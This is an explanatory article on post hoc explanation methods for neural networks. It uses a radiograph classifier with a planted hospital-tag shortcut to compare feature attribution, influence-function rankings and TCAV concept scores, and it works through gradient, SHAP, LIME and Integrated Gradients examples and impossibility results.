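# Feature attribution, training-point ranking and post hoc concept attribution: what each explains and how each fails

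## What are the three families of explanation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets the parameters from examples, and nobody writes down the rule that results. A post hoc explanation is a computation meant to recover part of that rule from a trained network without changing the network. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) cites a review that found about 46 ways of doing this for images alone. Three families cover much of the practice. Feature attribution gives a score to each part of an input. Training-point ranking orders the training examples by their estimated effect on an output. Concept attribution scores properties that a person has named, such as "striped" or "wrist", by how much the network's internal representation of them affects the output.

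The three are easiest to tell apart on a single case.

### A tag on a radiograph

Radiologists judge the maturity of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do the same. Each network classified X-rays into five classes, from infancy through pre-puberty to post-puberty, and learned from 12,282 images from a 2017 Radiological Society of North America competition.

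The experimenters then pasted a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", onto the pre-puberty radiographs and trained a new network on the altered data. The tag was a shortcut, or spurious signal, meaning a property that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, which here was judging the age of a hand. To check that the network had learned to rely on the tag, they added it to radiographs that the network had placed in other classes and measured how often its answer switched to pre-puberty.

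The tag was planted for convenience, but networks also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture detection model that had come to rely on the type of scanner that produced each image.

Suppose an engineer who doesn't know about the tag has to decide whether a hospital can use the spoiled network. If her test images come from the same source, with the same tags, the network's accuracy will look fine. She picks a radiograph of a pre-puberty hand with "MGH" on it, which the network classifies correctly, and asks why it gave that answer.

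The network receives her radiograph as a grid of 299 by 299 grey values, or 89,401 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations for that image. The last layer outputs five numbers, one class score (or logit) for each age class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The activations change with every image, but the network's parameters stay fixed after training.

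Training also needs a measure of error. For a training example $z$, meaning an image together with its correct label, the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how far the network with parameters $\theta$ is from the right answer. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Training uses gradients. A gradient lists how fast one number changes when each of several others changes slightly. During training, the one number is the loss and the others are the parameters. After training, we can also take the gradient of the pre-puberty score with respect to the pixels or the activations of a middle layer. The best-known methods in all three families use some kind of gradient.

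### Three answers about one image

Feature attribution gives the engineer 89,401 scores, one per pixel. Because the scores have the same shape as the radiograph, she can lay them over it as a heat map. The map is meant to show which parts of this image mattered for this class score. If the method works, the letters "MGH" are bright and the bones are dark.

The engineer has to choose the right output to explain. The tag is tied to pre-puberty, so a map of the late-puberty score may not show it. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class to which the suspected shortcut belongs. The map's scores also mark positions without naming what is there, so the engineer has to decide whether a bright patch means "hospital tag" or, say, "high contrast near the edge of the film".

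Training-point ranking traces a model's predictions back to its training data. Most earlier work took the model as given and examined how it arrived at a prediction. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked a counterfactual question: how would a prediction change if one particular training example had not been there? Answering this directly for every example would mean retraining the network 12,282 times, leaving out a different radiograph each time. An influence function is a formula that estimates the answer without the retraining.

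The engineer receives a list of training radiographs ranked by their estimated effect on the model's prediction for her test image. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a positive score to mean that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score to mean that removing it would raise that confidence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a typical opponent, meaning an example with a negative score, as one that the model treats as similar to the test input but that has a different label.

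For the spoiled network, tagged pre-puberty hands should fill the top of the list. A sound network would also be expected to put pre-puberty hands there, so the evidence is in the tags on those images. The list doesn't mark the tags, so someone has to look at the images and notice what they share.

Concept attribution instead starts with a human idea and looks for it in the network. The engineer must first suspect the tag. She then collects some images with the tag and some without, and runs both sets through the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called TCAV, which finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates the two sets. This direction, called the concept activation vector (CAV), represents "tag" inside the network, to the extent that anything does. For her radiograph, the method computes a signed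 number that shows whether the pre-puberty score would rise or fall, and how fast, if the activations moved slightly along that direction.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the same procedure on the anatomy that a radiologist would inspect: three sets of finger joints, the radius, the ulna and the wrist, with 325 images for each concept. The result is a short bar chart, which has a bar for "tag" only if someone thought to include that concept.

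### One form, different scopes

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that attribution methods share a common form: a function that takes a given output and assigns scores to some set of things. They had a slightly different trio in mind, but the description fits this one too. For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a class $k$,

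$$g(f, x, k) = (s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_m)$$

where $s_1$ to $s_m$ are the scores. For the engineer's radiograph, $m$ is 89,401 if the scores go to pixels and 12,282 if they go to training images. If they go to concepts, $m$ is however many concepts she wrote down. The size of the image fixes the length of the first list and the size of the training set fixes the second. The third depends on her imagination.

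The three families' scores share a form but not a unit. A pixel's score refers to a change in the input, a training image's score to a change in the training run, and a concept's score to a change in the activations, so it makes no sense to ask whether the tag's pixels "matter more" than some training image. Scores within one family can also differ in meaning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute outputs to training data by retrieving the documents that their model represents most similarly, and they state explicitly that this measures similarity and not influence. Such a ranking can look just like Koh and Liang's, but it doesn't show what would happen if a document were missing from the training data.

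The families also differ in scope. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows standard usage in calling an explanation local if it concerns the prediction for one input and global if it concerns trends in the model's behaviour over many. A heat map is local. Kim and colleagues illustrate the limitation with heat maps for two pictures of cats, where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. The maps don't show how important ears are to the class "cat", so a person has to look through many pictures and form an impression.

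Influence scores are local too, because the formula contains the loss on one particular test input. A different radiograph would rank the 12,282 training images differently. This is easy to forget because the ranked items come from the training set, which makes the list look like a description of training in general.

TCAV produces both kinds. The signed number for the engineer's radiograph is local. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs for which that number is positive. If 90 out of 100 pre-puberty radiographs had a positive sensitivity to "tag", the score would be 0.9. The score describes the class, so you can't tell from it whether her radiograph was among the 90, or how strongly the tag moved the prediction in any of them.

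### Looking right and being right

If the heat map had highlighted the wrist and finger joints, a radiologist would have found it convincing, because radiologists look there too. But it would have been a false explanation of how the spoiled network made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They think it is dangerous to conflate the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation.

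It also doesn't help to show that people work better with the explanations than without them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would have anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

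Nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Madsen and colleagues propose two conditions for evidence of faithfulness. First, the scores should predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model or its input. Second, training should have prepared the model for that kind of intervention, because otherwise its reaction may reflect only how it handles strange inputs. On the radiograph, testing the first condition means erasing the tag and comparing the actual drop in the pre-puberty score with the drop that the attribution implies. The second condition depends on whether the network's training included radiographs with a blank patch where the tag was.

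The experimenters made the network depend on the planted tag and checked that it did, so they can judge an explanation without asking anyone whether it looks sensible.

Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it differs from the model. They consider it unproductive to call a method unfaithful because of one such counterexample, and would rather know how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems right to me as a standard for practical use, though a counterexample still matters when it resembles the case at hand.

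### Where the grouping comes from

The methods developed separately. Influence functions, for example, were used in robust statistics decades before Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks. Adebayo presented the three together in a workshop talk, *Detecting model reliance on spurious signals is challenging for post hoc explanation* (2021), and the 2022 paper, with Michael Muelly, Hal Abelson and Been Kim, tested whether any of them exposes a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. Kim was also the lead author of the TCAV paper. Madsen and colleagues use the same three families to organise their 2026 work, and phrase them as plain questions about what in the input mattered, which ideas inside the model were responsible, and where the output comes from. Adebayo is an author of that work too, so the grouping has survived partly because of one line of research.

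The division into three families leaves things out, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats attribution as the narrow problem of dividing one prediction among its features, within a wider field that includes explanations by example, concept, rule and counterfactual. A counterfactual explanation would show the engineer a radiograph very like hers that the network classifies differently, which none of the three families does.

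The most similar alternative classification, by Zhang and colleagues, also includes features and training data, but its third family is model components instead of concepts. A component is a part of the network, such as a neuron, a layer, a circuit of connected parts or, in language models, an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. To score a component, a researcher might disable it or overwrite its activation and record how the output changes.

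Unlike a concept, a component has an exact location known from the architecture, but what it does has to be discovered. Component attribution on the engineer's radiograph might show that one neuron in a middle layer contributes heavily to the pre-puberty score. Someone would then have to find out whether this neuron responds to the tag, to bright edges, or to several unrelated things. With a concept, we start with the meaning and look for where the network represents it. "Tag" may have no neuron of its own, which is why a CAV is a direction across all the activations of a layer.

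Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person can read. A component supplies the variable. Training a classifier to find the tag in the activations starts from the description instead. The classifier may succeed because the layer contains information about the tag, even if the network doesn't use it. Component scores avoid this risk. TCAV goes further than such a classifier by measuring how the class score responds to changes along the direction the classifier has found.

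Some methods are hard to place in one family. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a few active items from a large dictionary, and people name the items afterwards. Zhang and colleagues classify it as component attribution, while Madsen and colleagues discuss it as an attempt at concept attribution. If an item was active on the "MGH" radiographs, the engineer could discover the tag without having thought of it first, but only if she or whoever labelled the dictionary recognised what activated the item.

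## How does feature attribution score an input?

Two feature attribution methods can give quite different heat maps for the engineer's radiograph, mainly because they measure different things. Some methods measure how the class score responds when a pixel changes slightly. Others measure how the score changes when the pixel is removed, which requires choosing a value to put in its place.

A function with two inputs is enough to show the difference:

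$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

At the input (2, 3), the output is 6. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Pixels normally interact in a neural network too.

### Changing a feature slightly

In a linear model, importance is easy to read off, because each pixel has a fixed weight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks. Close to one particular image $I_0$, a linear function approximates the class score $S_c$, and its weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels:

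$$S_c(I)\approx w^\top I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

We compute the weights by running the image forward through the network and then backpropagating from the chosen class score to the pixels. Backpropagation works layer by layer and also computes the gradients used in training. A single backward pass gives every pixel's score. Simonyan and colleagues then take the absolute values and, for colour images, keep the largest one across each pixel's colour channels.

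For the product, the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$, so the scores are (3, 2). The 3 means that a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output by three times as much. It doesn't mean that $x_1$ is responsible for 3 of the 6 units. On the radiograph, the gradient at the letters "MGH" measures how the output would change if the tag were slightly fainter or brighter, but the engineer wants to know how it would change if the tag were missing.

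Gradient times input is an attempt to get from the first quantity to the second. It multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The result estimates how much the output would change if we set the feature to zero and the gradient stayed constant along the way. For the product, this gives (6, 6). *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that the estimate is exact in a linear model, because $x_iw_i$ is that feature's part of the total. It also notes that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper without adding information about the network.

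The same researchers were mainly concerned with noise. Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled with pixels that look random to a person. They moved an image a very short distance, to another image that a person couldn't tell apart from the first, and watched the gradient at one pixel. It swung sharply although the network classified every image along the way correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient map $M_c$ over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

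$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_c(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little further visible difference. In the product example, the noise cancels out on average, so the scores stay at (3, 2).

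A SmoothGrad score is the feature's average sensitivity over many noisy copies of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that the signed average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the noise. So part of the speckle disappears because the method describes a smoother model than the one the hospital would use. Smilkov and colleagues compared the methods by eye on 200 random images, and they allow that the speckle could accurately reflect how networks classify. Their comparison is evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are easier to read, but it doesn't show whether they are more faithful to the network.

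### Taking features away

Occlusion answers the engineer's question more directly. It replaces a feature with a baseline value, the stand-in for "feature absent", and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ set to its baseline value})$$

Early work on images removed part of the input by sliding a grey square across the picture, and recorded how the model's output changed at each position. When the output is the product of two features and equals 6, setting either feature to zero lowers it to 0, so the scores are (6, 6). Each score is correct, but they add up to 12, twice the output, because each is measured with the other feature still present.

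The opposite error, scoring a feature at 0 when the model uses it, is worse for someone looking for a shortcut. Suppose the output is the larger of two features, $\max(x_1,x_2)$, at (1, 1). Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion scores both at 0. The same could happen with a radiograph that has two identical hospital tags. Zhang and colleagues say the general weakness of perturbing features one at a time is that it misses their combined effects.

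LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, removes features in random combinations. For an image it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels.
2. Draw random masks $z$, with a 1 for each patch that stays and a 0 for each patch that goes. An average of neighbouring pixels replaces a removed patch.
3. Run the network on each masked image.
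4. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the network's output from the mask, giving more weight to masks that leave the image nearly intact.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the fit as

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[f(h_x(z))-g(z)\big]^2+\Omega(g),\qquad g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_iz_i$$

Here $h_x$ turns a mask into a masked image, $\pi$ is the weight of each mask and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The LIME scores are the coefficients $\phi_i$. Each is the slope for a patch's presence in the best linear fit to the model's outputs on a weighted sample of masked images.

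If zero stands for absence, the product has only four masks, with outputs 6, 0, 0 and 0. With equal weights and no penalty, LIME's coefficients are (3, 3). If each removed feature halves a mask's weight, they become (4, 4). With a very steep weighting, they approach occlusion's (6, 6). The network and the input are the same in all three cases. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME chooses these weights heuristically.

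### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players who earned it together. In feature attribution the features are the players. Start with every feature absent, add them back one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present,

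$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

For the product with baseline (0, 0), if $x_1$ changes from its baseline value first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0. If $x_1$ changes second, the output rises from 0 to 6. The average change is 3, and the same holds for $x_2$, so the scores are (3, 3).

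If (1, 1) represents absence instead, the output starts at 1. Adding $x_1$ first raises it from 1 to 2, a gain of 1; adding $x_1$ second raises it from 3 to 6, a gain of 3. The average is 2. For $x_2$ the gains are 2 and 4, with an average of 3. The scores are now (2, 3), so $x_2$ ranks higher, whereas the gradient ranked $x_1$ higher and the zero baseline gave a tie. The claim that "$x_1$ mattered more" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the method and, often, the baseline.

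Lundberg and Lee's version, called SHAP, defines $v(S)$ as the output we would expect if we knew only the features in $S$, instead of using a single baseline. A feature's SHAP score is its average contribution to moving the output from the value expected when no features are known to the actual value. Because $v(S)$ is hard to compute, their approximations treat the features as independent and fill in absent ones with values from other examples.

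The shortcut changes the meaning of the score when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. Independent filling gives $x_2$ a score of 0, while true conditional expectations give it half the credit, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The score of 0 describes what the model computes and seems better for debugging. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, some researchers prefer conditional expectations for risk management because independent filling tests the model on combinations that never occur.

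Exact Shapley values need an output for every subset of features. Twenty features already have about a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids the full count by running LIME's regression on a sample of masks, with no penalty and with these weights:

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite for the full mask and the empty mask, which forces the fitted model to match the network exactly at both. They prove that with all masks included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. On the product, the regression that gave (4, 4) under the halving rule now gives (3, 3).

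### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ rises with $x$ until it reaches 1, then saturates, meaning it stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output by 1. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with noise of 20% on a range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, which gives a score of about 0.006. If a bright "MGH" already supplies all the evidence the network can use, a gradient map could be dark on the letters that decided the answer.

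Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by looking at gradients along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages each feature's gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

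For $\min(x,1)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which correctly equals the change in output.

For the product with baseline (0, 0), the average gradient along the line is (1.5, 1). Multiplying by the distances, 2 and 3, gives scores of (3, 3). With baseline (1, 1), the average gradient is (2, 1.5) and the distances are 1 and 2, so the scores are (2, 3). Both pairs of scores match the Shapley values for the same baselines.

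Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller feature all along the straight line between the two points. Shapley values give each feature half because changing either one alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who published the example, say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. An Integrated Gradients score is a feature's share of the change in output as all features move together from the baseline to the input, so it doesn't predict the effect of removing that feature alone.

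In code, the integral is approximated by a sum of gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ and using more points if they don't. This takes much less computation than estimating Shapley values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even one random order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

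One suggested baseline for images is a black image, which contains no objects and so gets a score near zero from an object recogniser. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls that choice almost always wrong for images and recommends a blurred or average image. The objection has some merit for radiographs, where much of the film is black. Those pixels have the same value in the baseline and the input, so they score exactly 0 even if the network relies on their being dark.

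### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active for the image. Guided Backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as masking out any unit with a negative activation in the forward pass or a negative contribution in the backward pass.

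*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a bright pixel then has at least one path to the output along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. The method discards evidence against the class at each layer. The maps are clean partly because many of their values are zero.

The product isn't made of ReLUs, so the method has no score for it, but $\min(x,1)$ shows the price of the rule. For any $x$ that isn't negative, two small networks compute this function:

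$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

At $x=2$ the only unit in the first network is inactive, so the score is 0. In the second network both units are active, with backward signals of +1 and −1. Ordinary backpropagation adds them and gives 0. Guided Backpropagation discards the −1 and gives 1. The two networks have the same output, but Guided Backpropagation scores the input differently in each, which violates a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

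### Completeness and linearity

Much of the theory of feature attribution consists of axioms, or conditions that scores ought to meet. Two of them matter most here. A method has completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

If the baseline is a distribution, as in SHAP, the average output over that distribution replaces $f(x')$. Lundberg and Lee call essentially the same condition "local accuracy".

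Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, $f=a f_1+b f_2$, each feature's score for $f$ should be the same weighted sum of its scores for $f_1$ and $f_2$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble whose models vote with fixed weights, and whose explanations should be combined with the same weights. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) define linearity differently in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. In their definition, if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature should receive the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

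| Method | Product at (2, 3) | Sum (true change: 6) | min(x, 1) at 2 | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | 5 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | 12 | 0 | Only for linear models | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | (3, 2) | 5 | about 0.006 | No | Yes |
| Occlusion to 0 | (6, 6) | 12 | 1 | Only without interactions | Yes |
| LIME, halving weights | (4, 4) | 8 | 1 | Not in general | Yes, without a penalty |
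| Shapley values, baseline 0 | (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | undefined | – | 0 or 1 | No | No |

The last column uses the ensemble definition and assumes signed scores. Taking absolute values, as the original saliency maps do, breaks linearity because +3 from one model and −3 from another no longer cancel. LIME also loses linearity if its penalty forces small coefficients to zero.

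Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. A method that gave the entire difference to the first pixel and nothing to the others would satisfy it, and would even be linear in the ensemble sense. Further axioms are needed to rule out such methods. One, often called dummy, requires a score of 0 for a feature that the function doesn't depend on. Another, symmetry, requires equal scores for features with equal values and interchangeable roles.

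Enough axioms leave only one method, but which one depends on the set of methods considered. Lundberg and Lee prove that once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores of LIME's additive form that meet local accuracy and two other conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path from baseline to input that always respects symmetry. The theorems don't conflict, because they select from different sets of methods, and neither determines which baseline the engineer should use.

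The axioms also don't guarantee that a user can answer her question from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for some questions about a model's behaviour near an input, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing.

### Fitting a simple model near the input

LIME openly fits a simple model to a complicated one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that seven other methods can be written the same way, including all those in the table except Guided Backpropagation. Each chooses a linear model $g$ that stays close to the network $f$ on random variations of the input $x_0$:

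$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

The neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$ determines which variations $\xi$ count, and the loss $\ell$ determines what "close" means. The scores are the weights of $g$.

To derive SmoothGrad, let $\xi$ be Gaussian noise added to the input, and let the loss be the squared difference between the gradients of the network $f$ and the linear model $g$. Because $g$ has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, the average loss is smallest when $w$ is the mean of the network's gradients at the noisy inputs, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks to zero, this mean becomes the plain gradient.

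| Method | Variations of the input | What the simple model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Added noise, shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Added Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | The whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | The drop in output |
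| LIME | Random masks, with nearby ones weighted more | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |

Each simple model is reliable only for the input changes it was fitted to. The gradient's model of the product is $6+3(x_1-2)+2(x_2-3)$. At (2.1, 3.1) it predicts 6.5, close to the true value of 6.51, but at (0, 0) it predicts −6 when the true value is 0. Occlusion's model correctly predicts the loss from removing either feature alone, but it predicts a loss of 12 for removing both, when the true loss is 6. Han and colleagues prove that however well a simple model fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model for the whole input space. Which explanation is best therefore depends on which changes to the input it has to predict.

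They also tested the idea on a small network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 health and economic measures. When they set the features each method had ranked as unimportant to zero, the methods that scale or remove features did best, because the output changed least. When they added noise to those features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of test therefore largely decides which method does best, which matters when a paper introduces a new method together with a new benchmark.

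The two groups use different units. On a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient and SmoothGrad return $w_i$, the effect per unit of the feature, while the others return $w_ix_i$, an amount of output. Han and colleagues recommend the first group for continuous data because it recovers the model itself. That advice suits someone who wants to know the local slope. The engineer wants to know what the tag contributed, so the amount is more useful, and the first group also fails under saturation.

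The common form fits some methods more loosely than others. Occlusion fits only with a special target, the drop in output. Han and colleagues also concede that LIME's use of masks isn't true function approximation when the network's inputs are continuous, because $f$ and $g$ then take different kinds of input. Still, the framework explains why methods disagree without assuming that one of them has a bug.

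### Scoring the tokens of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. To apply feature attribution, we pick one generated token and score the tokens before it. With removal methods, we delete or replace an earlier token and measure how the probability of the generated token changes. Gradient methods can't be applied to tokens directly, because a token such as "wrist" can't change by a small amount. But the network first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and we can take the gradient with respect to those numbers. Summing the Integrated Gradients scores across a token's embedding gives one score for the token and preserves completeness.

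Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. It corresponds to no actual text, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In a system translating "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, most of the credit for "und" went to "and". The network was so nonlinear that computing the scores took 100 to 1,000 steps. In a second model, which sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, the scores identified "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer and the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The model's use of "charles" is a small shortcut of the kind the engineer is looking for.

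The tools have changed less since then than the models have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, still lists Integrated Gradients and LIME for text classifiers built on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It also lists two methods specific to transformers. Attention rollout takes the weights each layer uses to mix information between positions and multiplies them across successive layers. Transformer relevance propagation passes the output score backward through the network while keeping the total constant at each layer.

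According to the survey, attribution for large language models is largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, gradients take a lot of compute in models with a trillion parameters, and the right unit to score might be a token, a phrase or a whole document. The survey's literature search, done in early 2025, covered work published up to the end of 2024, so its assessment may understate progress since then.

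The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so with a linear method we can score the whole answer by adding up the scores for each token. But each token's scores are computed with the earlier part of the answer held fixed. If a word in the prompt led the model to write an intermediate step, and that step led to the conclusion, the step gets the credit in the conclusion's scores and the prompt word can get almost none.

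## When do feature attributions mislead?

A method can compute its scores correctly and still lead the reader to a false conclusion. Suppose the engineer's heat map highlights the letters "MGH". She may infer that fading the letters would lower the pre-puberty score, that they correlate with the label in the training data, or that the network learned to use them. She may also expect another method, or another equally accurate network, to produce a similar map. Critics of feature attribution have found cases where each of these inferences fails. The usual defence is that the scores were correct about something else. This is often true, but it means the scores support fewer conclusions than the engineer thought.

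### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user must decide from the scores alone how the output behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether it rises or falls. Her specificity is the probability that she answers "rises" when the output rises, and her sensitivity is the probability that she answers "falls" when it falls. Both are defined for the least favourable model.

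A user who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$. The main theorem is that a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, can't guarantee her anything better:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Two functions of a single feature show why:

$$f(t)=t,\qquad g(t)=3t-2t^2$$

With the baseline at 0 and the input at $t=1$, both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But at $t=1$ the slope of $f$ is $+1$, while the slope of $g$ is $3-4=-1$. A small increase in $t$ therefore raises $f$ and lowers $g$, a difference that can't be detected from the score alone.

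A feature can score 0 and still affect the output. The function $\max(t,1-t)$ equals 1 at both $t=0$ and $t=1$, so its score is 0, yet near $t=1$ its output rises exactly as fast as $t$ does. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

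The general proof uses the same trick. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score, then bend the function outside that neighbourhood until the total change from the baseline matches the score. The trick has two requirements:

- The baseline has to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood. A black image will normally do, and so will a set of training examples if even one of them is far enough away.
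- The class of possible models has to include functions that follow the chosen behaviour near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

These methods do recover the behaviour of linear models, in which a feature's effect is the same at every input. For richer models, the result is more severe than the theorem of Han and colleagues, which guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, because here the failure can occur right around the input the user asked about.

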